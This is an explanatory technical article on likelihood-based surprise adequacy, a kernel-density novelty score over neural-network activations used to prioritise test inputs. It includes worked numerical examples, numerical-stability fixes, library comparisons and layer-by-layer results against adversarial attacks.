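# Kernel density likelihood of hidden-layer activations as a novelty score for test inputs

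## What the score measures and where it comes from

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is a novelty score for the inputs of a trained neural network. To compute it, a tester gives the network one input, records the activity of some of its internal units, and estimates how improbable that pattern of activity is given the patterns that the training data produced. A higher score means a less familiar pattern. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced the score as an aid to software testing in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). It uses kernel density estimation, a statistical method that Murray Rosenblatt and Emanuel Parzen developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

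Testers want such a score because labels are expensive. A label is the correct answer for an input, such as the digit shown in a handwritten image, and usually a person has to supply it. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a severe case of what software engineers call the oracle problem. People build learning systems to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, so a tester often cannot tell right output from wrong without extra work. Inputs, by contrast, are plentiful. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) points to recordings from deployed systems and to automatically generated inputs, which cost far more to label than to generate. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework that runs LSA alongside other test measures, still describes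 testers as having a large pool of candidates and a small labelling budget.

A novelty score ranks a pool of unlabeled test inputs. The tester labels the most novel inputs first, expecting the network to err most on them, though it may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Weiss and Tonella therefore distinguish between using a ranking to find inputs that the network gets wrong and using it to choose data for the next round of training, which calls for inputs that the old training set under-represented, whether or not the network got them right. LSA measures unfamiliarity, so its value for finding faults depends on how often the network fails on unfamiliar inputs.

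### From activations to a density

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron in a typical layer computes one number, its activation value, from the numbers in the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Kim and colleagues use the term activation trace for the list of activation values that one input produces in a chosen set of neurons. For a layer of 100 neurons, each trace is a list of 100 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Running the training set through the network gives one such point for each training input. A new input is surprising if its point lies in a region with few training points.

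A probability density measures how thinly the data are spread around a given point. A density is a curve (or, in more dimensions, a surface) that is high where values are common and low where they are rare, with a total area of 1 underneath. A histogram is a crude estimate of the density, made by cutting the range into bins and counting the values in each, and it jumps at the edges of the bins. A kernel density estimate avoids the jumps by placing a smooth bump on every data point and averaging the bumps.

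Take a single neuron and four training inputs, with activation values 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 4.0. Place a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump on each value and set the bandwidth, which is the width of the bumps, to h = 0.5. At a distance u from its centre each bump has the height

1 / (h√(2π)) · exp(−u² / 2h²)

which is 0.798 at the centre. Now suppose that a new input produces the activation 3.0. It lies 4, 3, 2 and 2 bandwidths from the four training values, and at those distances the bumps have heights of 0.0003, 0.0089, 0.1080 and 0.1080. Their average is 0.056, the estimated density at 3.0. The same calculation for other new inputs gives:

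| Activation of the new input | Estimated density f | LSA = −log f |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.441 | 0.82 |
| 3.0 | 0.056 | 2.88 |
| 6.0 | 0.000067 | 9.61 |
| 8.0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 33.61 |

The value 1.5 lies among the training values and gets a low score. The value 3.0 falls in the gap between 2.0 and 4.0 and gets a higher score. A check against the training minimum and maximum would not flag 3.0, because it lies within that range.

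Real traces have many numbers, but the recipe is the same. Write a(x) for the activation trace of input x, and x₁ to xₙ for the n training inputs. Then

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K_H(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

where log is the natural logarithm and K_H is a Gaussian bump whose width in every direction depends on a bandwidth matrix H. Testers normally derive H from the covariance matrix of the training traces, a square table that holds the variance of each neuron on its diagonal and, in every other cell, a number for how strongly two neurons rise and fall together.

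Kim and colleagues' formula estimates a density over whole traces, although they describe the method as estimating the density "of each activation value", which could suggest a separate curve for every neuron. A density over whole traces can detect a combination of values that never occurred in training, even when each value is ordinary on its own. For example, two neurons might always be either both high or both low on the training data, while a test input makes one high and the other low.

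### Why a logarithm, and why the result is not a probability

The minus sign gives rare inputs high scores. The logarithm changes the scale but keeps the order of the inputs, so a tester who only wanted a ranking could sort by the density itself, lowest first. Between the activations 6.0 and 8.0 in the table, the density falls by a factor of about 26 billion, while LSA rises from 9.61 to 33.61. Far from the data, the score grows roughly with the square of the distance to the nearest training value, so testers can plot and compare scores. Computing the logarithm directly also avoids rounding very small densities to zero. In 2018 Kim and colleagues set the upper end of the LSA range for one of their networks at 2,000. That score corresponds to a density of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, and double-precision numbers can't represent positive values much below 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that computed the density first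 would round it to zero.

The score's name and formula both come from information theory, where the surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. *Is Surprisal in Issue Trackers Actionable?* (2022) applies that definition to software engineering texts, where a word has high surprisal if it is improbable given the words before it. Kim and colleagues describe taking the negative logarithm of the density as common practice for measuring rareness, and cite medical work on epileptic convulsions and on early warning of a patient's decline.

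LSA, however, replaces the probability in that definition with a density, which is probability per unit of activation. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow interval gives the approximate probability of an activation in that interval. In the example, the estimated chance of an activation between 1.45 and 1.55 is about 0.44 × 0.1, or 4.4%. A density can exceed 1, so LSA can be negative, unlike a true surprisal. With a bandwidth of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the density at 1.5 becomes 1.99 and LSA becomes −0.69.

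LSA also depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 and widening the kernels to match would divide the density by 10 for each neuron in the trace. LSA would rise by 2.30 per neuron, or 230 for a trace of 100 neurons. The increase would be the same for every input, so the ranking would not change.

A single LSA value therefore has no meaning outside the fit that produced it. In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, the extended journal version of their work, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) set the LSA range by hand for each network. They used −180 to 2,000 for a network that reads handwritten digits and −70 to 0 for one that predicts steering angles from camera images. A score of 5 would be above the steering range but near the bottom of the digit range.

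### One density per class

For classifiers, Kim and colleagues recommend grouping the training inputs by the class the network assigns them, fitting a separate density estimate to each group, and scoring a new input only against the estimate for its predicted class. They reason that inputs of one class should have similar traces, and that an input can be unusual for its class without being unusual for the training set as a whole.

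The four training values show how much fitting the density to each class separately can change the score. Suppose the network classifies the inputs at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 as cats and the input at 4.0 as a truck. A new input also has activation 4.0, but the network classifies it as a cat because of its other neurons. Against all four training values, the density at 4.0 is 0.20 and LSA is 1.61, which is unremarkable. Against the three cats alone, with the same bandwidth, the density is 0.00009 and LSA is 9.31. The input looks like a truck on this neuron but is classified as a cat, a mismatch that a tester would want to examine and that the pooled fit hides.

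The per-class fit exposes a wrong prediction only if the input's trace lies away from the traces of the class that the network wrongly chose. If an input misclassified as a cat has a trace in the middle of the cat traces, its score will be low and it will look safe. Networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, have no classes to split by, so the tester has to fit all the traces together.

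### Origin in the detection of adversarial examples

The per-class density predates LSA. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used it in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* to try to detect adversarial examples without knowing which attack had produced them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a particular network give a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't cause such an error.

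They started from the common belief that natural images occupy a thin, curved region (a manifold) in the space of all possible pixel values, and that each class occupies a part of it. An attack changes the network's answer but not what a person sees, so they argued that it must push the image off the manifold without moving it properly onto the new class's part. The density of the predicted class should then be low at the attacked image. They measured density on the last hidden layer because earlier work suggested that deeper layers straighten out the tangled regions of pixel space. In a small demonstration on handwritten digits, they tracked the densities during a step-by-step attack. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed.

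Feinman and colleagues also described where the method should fail. Density easily reveals an attacked image that ends up far from the region of its new class, but it gives little warning when the image lands close to that region. The image may then be in a pocket well away from the boundary between the classes, or at a point where both classes and the boundary lie close together. The researchers therefore combined density with a second signal, the spread of the network's predictions when they switched off random neurons, and the two together detected attacks better than density alone.

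One of their 2017 detectors already used the LSA formula, placing a threshold on the negative logarithm of the kernel density. They grouped the training inputs by true label and used a single number for the bandwidth, whereas Kim and colleagues group by predicted class and use a matrix. Kim and colleagues call LSA an extension of this work. Their main contribution was to propose the score as a measure of how useful any input is for testing, whether or not it has been attacked. They tried it on driving networks as well as image classifiers.

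### The case against counting neurons

Software testers have long judged a set of tests by coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. A neural network's decisions don't correspond to branches in its code, so researchers instead measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs push above some threshold. Kim and colleagues objected that testers can learn little about any single input from such counts. One image may activate more neurons than another simply because of what it depicts, which doesn't help the tester decide which of the two is worth labelling.

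A finer variant of coverage divides the range of each neuron's training activations into k sections and measures the fraction of sections that the tests reach. One input can reach at most one section per neuron, so its coverage is exactly 1/k if every activation stays within the training range. With k = 1,000, almost every ordinary input scores 0.001. If some neurons go outside their range, the score drops a little, but by the same amount whether they exceed it slightly or enormously. A density distinguishes these cases because it falls continuously with distance from the training activations. In 2023, Kim and colleagues raised the more basic objection that nobody knows what an individual neuron in a large network does, so nobody can say how useful it is to activate one more.

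In 2018 they qualified their alternative by writing that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising compared to training data", but later users have often dropped this qualification. Inputs with too little surprise only confirm that the network handles familiar material, while those with too much take effort to test even though the system will never meet them, such as a picture of a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. They therefore judged a set of tests by how evenly it spread over a range of scores up to some limit, rather than by how high its scores were.

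The qualification is sensible, but the theory gives no way to find the limit. Kim and colleagues chose it by hand for each network. A density estimate cannot distinguish a rare but realistic road scene from an irrelevant picture if their activations fall in regions of equally low density. A tester who labels the highest-scoring inputs first ignores the limit.

### The alternatives, and the measures for comparing them

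Researchers usually compare LSA with three other kinds of score. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), also from the 2018 paper, divides the distance from an input's trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Ju and colleagues, 2020) proposed Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) for work on autonomous driving. MDSA is the distance of a trace from the mean training trace, scaled by the inverse of the covariance matrix so that a given deviation counts for more in directions where the training traces vary little. A softmax score uses only the class probabilities that a classifier outputs, for instance 1 minus the largest.

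Researchers still use LSA, DSA and MDSA as reference points. For example, *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on choosing test inputs for fine-tuned networks, includes all three in its experiments.

Experiments of this kind need inputs that are known to be unusual, such as adversarial examples or corrupted inputs. Corrupted inputs are ordinary test images with noise, blur, altered contrast or similar damage of the sort that cameras and weather produce. Weiss and Tonella regard them as the more realistic test because an attacker needs the network to build an adversarial example, while a corruption is the same for every network.

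The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of two summary figures that recur in the results, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two altered images score 5 and 2 and two clean images score 3 and 1, the altered image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Studies differ in which cases they count as positive. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) followed the 2018 paper in testing only whether the score separates altered images from clean ones, so its AUC did not depend on whether the network classified the images correctly. A high AUC in such a test is evidence about novelty but not direct evidence about failures.

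The average percentage of faults detected (APFD) does concern failures. It measures how early a ranking places the inputs that the network gets wrong. For n inputs of which m fail,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing inputs) / (n·m) + 1 / (2n)

With ten inputs and two failures, a ranking that puts the failures in positions 1 and 3 scores 85%, and one that puts them in positions 9 and 10 scores 10%. Random order averages 50%. A perfect ranking scores only 90%, because the failures take up the first two positions. The maximum score falls as failures become more common.

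## Computing the score step by step

To compute LSA, a tester needs a trained network, its training inputs, a chosen layer and the test inputs. The output is one score for each test input. Most of the work concerns the training data, and the tester does that part only once for each trained network:

1. Run every training input through the network. Store its activation trace in the chosen layer and the class that the network predicts for it. (A convolutional layer produces a whole map of values for each of its filters, and testers usually average each map into one number.)
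2. Group the traces by predicted class. If the network outputs a number instead of a class, keep all the traces in one group.
3. Find the neurons whose activations hardly vary within some group, and delete them from every trace. Keep a list of the deleted neurons.
4. For each group, compute the covariance matrix of the traces and multiply it by the square of Scott's factor, a rule-of-thumb number that depends on the size of the group and the number of neurons. The result is the bandwidth matrix H.
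5. For each group, store the traces, the inverse of H and the logarithm of its determinant.

The remaining steps apply to each test input:

6. Run the input through the network and record its trace and its predicted class.
7. Delete the neurons on the list from step 3.
8. Compute the logarithm of the estimated density at the trace, using only the estimate for the predicted class.
9. Reverse the sign. The result is the LSA.

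Step 3 checks the variance within each group because a neuron can respond to trucks but be inactive for every cat. Such a neuron varies over the whole training set but has zero variance among the cats, and a covariance matrix with a zero on its diagonal has no inverse. Deleting the neuron from all the traces, not just those of the cats, ensures that every score is computed in the same number of dimensions.

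Fitting the estimate takes one matrix calculation per class, without the parameter search used to train a network. The fitted estimate has no short formula, so in step 8 the program compares the test trace with every stored trace of the class and has to keep them all.

Steps 1 and 6 must treat their inputs the same way. For example, the code that Kim, Feldt and Yoo released with their 2018 paper keeps pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5. A tester who feeds the same network test images with pixels from 0 to 255 will get high scores because of the mismatch, not because the images are novel. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, must be off in both steps, because otherwise the same image gives a different trace each time. Retraining the network changes its traces, so the tester then has to start again from step 1.

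### The kernel in several dimensions

Let d be the number of neurons left after step 3, n the number of training inputs in the class, and C the covariance matrix of their traces. The bandwidth matrix is

H = s²C, with Scott's factor s = n^(−1/(d+4))

and the bump on each training trace has, at a displacement u from its centre, the height

K_H(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |H|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ uᵀH⁻¹u)

where |H| is the determinant of H. With a single neuron, H is just the square of the bandwidth h, and the formula becomes the bell curve of the earlier example. With several neurons, the expression uᵀH⁻¹u takes the place of u²/h². It is a squared distance scaled by the covariance, as in MDSA, but LSA measures it from every training trace in the class, not just from the mean trace, and averages the resulting heights.

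The factors in front of the exponential keep the volume under each bump at 1. They are the same for every input scored against one class, so a tester with a single pooled estimate could leave them out without changing the ranking. Per-class fits need them because each class has its own H, and dropping them would shift some classes' scores relative to others.

Because step 4 comes after the grouping, splitting the data by class also changes the width of the bumps. In the earlier example, three cats have activations 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and a truck has 4.0. With Scott's factor, the bandwidth is 1.00 for all four inputs together and 0.40 for the cats alone, because the gap between the cats and the truck increases the pooled variance. According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, its density estimator works best on data with a single peak and tends to oversmooth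 data with several. Ten classes of images pooled together are likely to have several peaks, which is another reason to fit each class separately.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a class has four training inputs, with traces (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). Each neuron has a mean of 1, and every value lies 1 away from it, so the squared deviations add up to 4. Dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 4/3 for each neuron. The two neurons vary independently, so the off-diagonal entries of C are zero.

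Scott's factor is 4^(−1/6) = 0.794, and its square is 0.630. H therefore has 0.630 × 4/3 = 0.840 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The factor in front of the exponential is 1/(2π × 0.840) = 0.1895.

One test input has the trace (1,1), in the middle of the training traces, and another has the trace (5,1), well to the side of them. Because H is the same in both directions here, the exponent is the squared distance divided by 2 × 0.840.

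| Training trace | Squared distance from (1,1) | Exponential term | Squared distance from (5,1) | Exponential term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 0.304 | 26 | 0.0000002 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 0.304 | 10 | 0.0026 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 0.304 | 26 | 0.0000002 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 0.304 | 10 | 0.0026 |

For (1,1), the terms average 0.304. Multiplying by 0.1895 gives a density of 0.0576, and LSA is 2.85. For (5,1), the terms average 0.0013, the density is 0.000246, and LSA is 8.31. Nearly all of the density at (5,1) comes from the two nearer training traces, with the two farther ones contributing less than one part in ten thousand.

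### Densities too small for the computer

The example follows the formula, computing the exponentials first, then their average, then the logarithm. A program that uses this order fails on very surprising inputs because double precision rounds anything much below exp(−744) to zero, which is called underflow. If all the exponentials underflow, their average is zero and LSA becomes infinite.

A test trace of (60,1) in the two-neuron example is far enough away to cause this. Its exponents are about −2,003 for the two nearer training traces and −2,144 for the others, so all four exponentials round to zero. The same happens at (50,1), where the largest exponent is −1,372. Both inputs get an infinite score, so the program can't rank them, although (60,1) is clearly farther out. In single precision, which many networks use for their activations, the threshold for rounding to zero is much higher,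 at about exp(−103).

The remedy is to stay in logarithms throughout. Write eᵢ for half the scaled squared distance between the test trace and training trace i, so that each exponential term is exp(−eᵢ). Then

LSA(x) = log n + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log|H| − log Σᵢ exp(−eᵢ)

The last term is the only one that can underflow. Let m be the smallest of the eᵢ, which belongs to the nearest training trace. Taking the factor exp(−m) out of the sum gives

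log Σᵢ exp(−eᵢ) = −m + log Σᵢ exp(m − eᵢ)

This rearrangement is called the log-sum-exp trick. The term for the nearest trace is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot be zero. Other terms may still underflow, but only when they are too small to matter next to 1. At (60,1) the shifted terms are 1, 1 and two numbers near 10⁻⁶¹. Their sum is 2 and LSA is 2,005.5. At (50,1) LSA is 1,374.5, so both scores are finite and in the right order.

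Scores this large occur in practice. In 2018, Kim and colleagues set an upper limit of 2,000 for their network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and limits of 150, 100 and 5 for their other three networks. A double-precision density can't produce a finite LSA above about 744, so a program that took the logarithm last could appear to work on those three networks and then return infinite scores on MNIST.

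The determinant of H can underflow too. Kim and colleagues count 320 neurons in the MNIST network. If a trace contained all of them and H were diagonal with every diagonal entry equal to 0.01, the determinant would be 10⁻⁶⁴⁰, which the computer also rounds to zero. A program can avoid this by adding the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, which gives a log-determinant of about −1,474.

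### What "precision loss" might mean

Kim and colleagues calculated LSA one layer at a time. In their 2018 paper, they wrote that using all the neurons was infeasible because of "precision loss", but in a footnote they wrote that they used only subsets of neurons because the density estimate takes a lot of computation. They did not say which step of the calculation caused the loss of precision.

The problem is more likely to come from inverting the covariance matrix than from underflow, which working in logarithms prevents however many neurons there are. Adding neurons makes it more likely that the activations of some will rise and fall almost exactly together. For two neurons with variance 1 and correlation r, the determinant of the covariance matrix is 1 − r². If r is close enough to 1, the computer rounds this difference to 0 and stores a matrix with no inverse. Logarithms cannot restore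 the digits lost when the program formed the matrix.

Two remarks about the software support this reading. In the notes to their code, Kim and colleagues tell users who get an error about infinite or undefined values to raise the variance threshold, the activation variance below which the program drops a neuron. A higher threshold removes rows and columns from the covariance matrix but doesn't specifically address underflow in the sum. Weiss and Tonella expected crashes with many neurons and attributed them to an imprecise representation of the covariance matrix. Neither remark proves what went wrong in 2018, but a tester who gets such an error should inspect the matrix first.

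### SciPy's estimator and scikit-learn's

Few testers write their own density estimator. Two well-known Python libraries provide one: SciPy has the class gaussian_kde, and the machine-learning library scikit-learn has KernelDensity. The two give different scores and have been confused in the literature on LSA. Weiss and Tonella wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, all the public code accompanying papers on surprise adequacy used the scikit-learn implementation. They evidently meant SciPy's, because their footnote links to gaussian_kde, they call the class "GaussianKDE", and they describe crashes that come from the covariance matrix, which scikit-learn's estimator does not use.

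SciPy computes H from the full covariance matrix, as in step 4. Scikit-learn's KernelDensity uses one bandwidth for every direction, so there is no matrix to invert. Feinman and colleagues' 2017 detector did too. Using a single bandwidth avoids the failures of the covariance matrix but ignores differences of scale between neurons.

Multiplying the first neuron's activations in the two-neuron example by 10 shows the effect. The training traces become (0,0), (20,0), (0,2) and (20,2). We can then compare a test input at (10,1), in the middle of the training traces, with one at (0,5), where the second neuron is well above its training maximum of 2.

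| Test trace | Full covariance matrix, Scott's factor | Single width of 1 | Single width of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,1) | 5.16 | 52.34 | 6.95 |
| (0,5) | 10.62 | 7.72 | 7.09 |

With the covariance matrix, the middle input is much less surprising than the other, as it was before the change of scale. A single width of 1 reverses the order, because the middle input now lies 10 widths from every training trace along the first neuron. A single width of 10 suits the first neuron but smooths the density along the second so heavily that the two inputs score almost the same.

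Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before fitting would solve the problem in this example, but it would not account for correlations between neurons. To do that, the tester has to transform the traces so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. Scikit-learn's estimator, with its width set to Scott's factor, then gives the same scores as SciPy's apart from a constant for each class. But the transformation needs a usable covariance matrix, so scikit-learn's estimator loses the advantage of not requiring one. Anyone reproducing published LSA results should therefore use SciPy's estimator, or at least report which estimator produced the scores.

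SciPy's class expects the data array to have one row per dimension and one column per data point, whereas deep-learning libraries normally return one row per input. If the tester forgets to transpose an array of 5,000 inputs by 100 neurons, the class treats it as 100 points in 5,000 dimensions. The class also has separate methods for the density and its logarithm. Only the logarithm method, logpdf, is safe for LSA, because taking the logarithm of the density method's output brings the underflow back.

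### Three public programs

Kim and colleagues' program, sadl, is named after their method, surprise adequacy for deep learning systems. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella rewrote it in 2021 as surprise-adequacy. A third program, dnn-tip, is the library of test-ranking methods that Weiss and Tonella released with their 2022 study. The three programs differ in which steps they leave to the tester.

| | sadl | surprise-adequacy | dnn-tip |
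|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester supplies | A trained model and a dataset | A trained model, training data and a configuration | Activation traces that the tester has already collected |
| Who runs the network | The program, twice per input | The program, once per input | The tester |
| Grouping by class | A setting, on by default | A setting in the configuration | Only if the tester asks for it |

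In sadl, the script run.py runs an example on MNIST, and sa.py collects the traces and computes the scores. The example uses only the last hidden layer, with a variance threshold of 0.00001 and an upper limit of 2,000. The limit affects how the program counts coverage, the share of score ranges that the test set reaches. The program dates from the time of Python 3.5 and TensorFlow 1.9, and since April 2021 its front page has directed readers to the faster rewrite.

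Weiss and colleagues' main change for users was to separate the one-time setup from the scoring of each input. The function prep collects the training traces and fits the density estimates, and calc returns scores and predicted classes for any batch of test inputs. The original ran the network once for the prediction and again for the hidden activations, whereas the rewrite collects both in one pass. Weiss and colleagues tested the rewrite against the original and found the two functionally equivalent, so a tester can use either to reproduce the 2018 method.

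Both programs can save traces to disk and reuse them, so the tester does not have to repeat step 1. However, if the tester retrains the network and the program loads the old training traces, it will compare activations from two different networks and produce plausible but meaningless scores. Deleting the saved files after every retraining prevents this.

A tester using dnn-tip can fit a single pooled density without intending to. The basic example on its documentation page for these scores, *Surprise Adequacy*, creates an LSA object from the training activations alone. Without class labels, the object can only fit one density to all of them. To get the per-class version that Kim and colleagues recommend for classifiers, the tester has to wrap LSA in a second object, MultiModalSA, and supply the predicted classes of the training inputs. The page's per-class example passes only activations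 when scoring, but choosing the right density also requires the predicted class of each test input, so that call is worth checking against the installed version.

The library's documentation describes the density estimate as "not numerically stable" and suggests MDSA as the better choice in practice. To prevent crashes, the library adds a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which can make its scores differ slightly from those of the other two implementations. When the estimate still fails, which Weiss and Tonella describe as very rare, the library returns a score of 0.

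A failed score of 0 can be mistaken for a real one, because 0 is an ordinary value of LSA. If most of the other scores are positive, the failed input will rank near the bottom and look familiar. It will rank near the top if most of the densities exceed 1, since that makes the other scores negative. Testers who use dnn-tip should check the output for scores of exactly 0 before ranking inputs. They may also have to maintain the code themselves, because Ecosyste.ms' *dnn-tip*, a catalogue entry for the library, shows no changes to it for more than three years.

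The two-neuron example is a quick test of any of these programs or of a tester's own code. Given the four original training traces as a single class, an implementation that follows the formula should return 2.85 at (1,1), 8.31 at (5,1) and 2,005.5 at (60,1). An infinite score at (60,1) means the code takes the logarithm too late. If the scores are finite but wrong, the likely causes are a different bandwidth or an array that needs transposing.

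## Choosing the layer

Before computing scores, a tester has to choose which hidden layer to take the activation traces from. There are good arguments for both late and early layers.

The argument for using the last hidden layer is that the network computes its answer directly from it. In an image classifier, late layers respond to the features that separate the classes, while early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. The last hidden layer also tends to have a manageable number of neurons, which was one reason Feinman and colleagues used it in 2017.

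The argument for an early layer is that networks discard information. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the grain in a photograph, so training tends to remove it from the later layers' activations. In a plain chain of layers, each layer's only input is the output of the one before, so two inputs that produce identical activations in one layer produce identical activations in every later layer. If an input is unusual because of sensor noise or a colour cast, this may show in an early layer's activations but not in those of the last hidden layer.

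If the later layers remove the noise from an image, the network will probably classify it correctly, so missing it matters little to a tester looking for failures, though one looking for gaps in the training data may still want to find it. Early layers also preserve ordinary variation in lighting, background and position, which spreads out the training traces and can hide an unfamiliar object.

### Turning a convolutional layer into a trace

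Each filter in a convolutional layer slides across the image and produces a channel, a grid with one value for each position. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical case, the final feature stage of the image classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Averaging each channel gives a trace of 768 numbers. Listing every value at every position, called flattening, gives a trace of 37,632 numbers.

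The length of the trace is the number of dimensions d in the density estimate. A covariance matrix for the averaged traces has about 590,000 entries, while one for the flattened traces has about 1.4 billion and takes 11 gigabytes in double precision. A longer trace also needs more training inputs per class. Flattening is therefore practical only for small layers.

Averaging discards the positions of responses and dilutes local ones. A channel with the value 9.8 at one of its 49 positions and 0 everywhere else has an average of 0.2, the same as a channel with 0.2 at every position. A sticker on a road sign might cause the first pattern and a slight haze the second, but the channel would contribute the same number to both traces. The dilution is worse in early layers because their grids are larger. However, an averaged trace hardly changes when a familiar object moves within the image, whereas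 a flattened trace can change a lot.

A tester who cares about small local changes could use the maximum of each channel instead of the mean, which keeps the trace at the same length. The tester could also treat each position as a separate vector, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* does for a different purpose. With LSA, this would give 49 scores per image, which the tester would have to combine.

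In 2018, Kim and colleagues evidently counted each channel as one neuron instead of flattening their layers. They count 320 neurons in their entire MNIST network, but a small filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 28 × 28 digit produces more than 500 values per channel. They do not say whether a neuron's value is the mean of its channel. Anyone who needs to match their traces exactly can check the trace-collecting function in sa.py. For comparison, the code of an unrelated detection project, *layer output extractor*, takes the mean for convolutional and pooling layers.

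Numerical problems have also influenced the choice of layer. Weiss and Tonella observed that earlier LSA programs seem to have avoided crashes partly by using a layer with few neurons. Published layer choices may therefore reflect which layers the density estimator could handle rather than which layers detected novelty best.

### Traces from text and transformers

Text inputs raise a different problem because they vary in length. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, produces one vector in each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). A density estimate needs traces of equal length, so the tester has to select some of these vectors or combine them.

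Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* (2021), chose the trace according to the task:

| Task | What supplies the trace | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a whole text | The single vector into which the network condenses the text | The text |
| Labelling names and places in a sentence | The vector of the item to be labelled | Each labelled item |
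| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | The vectors of the answer's first and last tokens, joined end to end | The question and its passage |

They decided against one general rule, such as averaging over all tokens, because an average loses the differences between tokens. One strange name in a 30-word sentence contributes only a thirtieth of the average. Scoring each item separately avoids this, but a tester who sends whole sentences to be labelled then has to combine the scores, for example by taking the highest in each sentence. Joining two vectors, as in the question-answering task, doubles the number of dimensions.

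For text classification, the vector that feeds the final classification step is the natural equivalent of an image network's last hidden layer. Many transformers that read the whole text at once put a special token at the start and classify the text from that token's final vector. Models that generate text from left to right have no such token, and only their last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

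Kim and Yoo also plotted the traces. An image classifier's traces formed one cluster per class, but traces from a network that labels names and places formed several clusters within a single label. Such a label needs a density estimate with several peaks. They warned that traces from other locations in the same networks might behave differently, so their choices are a starting point, not a tested optimum. Comparing depths is simpler in one respect in a standard transformer than in a convolutional network, because the vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer.

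### Layer-by-layer results on handwritten digits

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested every layer of two image classifiers against five methods of making adversarial examples:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes one step, changing nearly every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error.
- BIM-A (basic iterative method) takes many smaller steps and stops as soon as the network's answer changes.
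- BIM-B takes the same kind of steps but continues after the answer has changed.
- JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) alters selected pixels that strongly influence the answer.
- C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer.

For each attack and layer, they fitted a logistic regression to the LSA values of 1,000 original and 1,000 attacked images, then measured the AUC on the remaining 9,000 of each. A logistic regression on a single number either keeps the order of the images or reverses it. If it keeps the order, its AUC is the same as that of LSA itself.

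These are their AUCs for LSA on MNIST, as percentages, so that chance is 50%:

| Layer | BIM-A | BIM-B | C&W | FGSM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 1 | 99.94 | 100.00 | 99.48 | 100.00 | 98.17 |
| Activation 2 | 99.46 | 100.00 | 99.23 | 100.00 | 94.42 |
| Pooling 1 | 99.73 | 100.00 | 99.61 | 100.00 | 99.08 |
| Activation 3 (last hidden) | 81.70 | 86.73 | 37.96 | 93.29 | 94.45 |

The last hidden layer, the best choice in theory, gives the lowest AUC for four of the five attacks. The example in Kim and colleagues' released code also uses this layer, so a tester who runs it unchanged gets the weakest layer in this table. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues listed layer choice among the known weaknesses of surprise adequacy and noted that it could lower the AUC from 0.99 to 0.82 within one network.

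### What an AUC below 50% means

The AUC of 37.96% for C&W is worse than chance. If we pick one attacked and one original image at random, the original has the higher LSA about 62% of the time, so attacked images usually score as less novel than originals. A tester who labelled the highest-scoring images first would reach the attacked ones later, on average, than a tester who worked in random order.

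A likely explanation is that C&W adjusts the image until the raw class outputs, which the network computes from the last hidden layer, favour a wrong class. A successful attack can therefore move the trace well into the region of the wrong class, while genuine test images include badly written digits near the edge of their own class. Feinman and colleagues had anticipated this kind of failure. The 2018 experiment did not test this explanation.

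The regression could have corrected the inversion by treating low scores as the sign of an attack, but it evidently did not. Kim and colleagues report that the sorted scores of the attacked and original images cross. If a minority of attacked images had very high scores, the regression could still have treated high scores as the sign of an attack, even though the original image scored higher in most pairs of an attacked and an original image. Their companion page, *SADL Experiment Result*, shows the sorted curves for every layer.

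Reversing the score by hand would not help either, because a tester does not know in advance which kind of unusual input will appear. It would raise the AUC for C&W to about 62% but lower the AUC for FGSM at the same layer from 93% to 7%.

DSA, which compares distances to the predicted class and to the other classes, reached 99.10% for C&W at the same layer. The traces from the last hidden layer therefore contained enough information to detect the attack, but the density of the predicted class alone was not enough to detect it.

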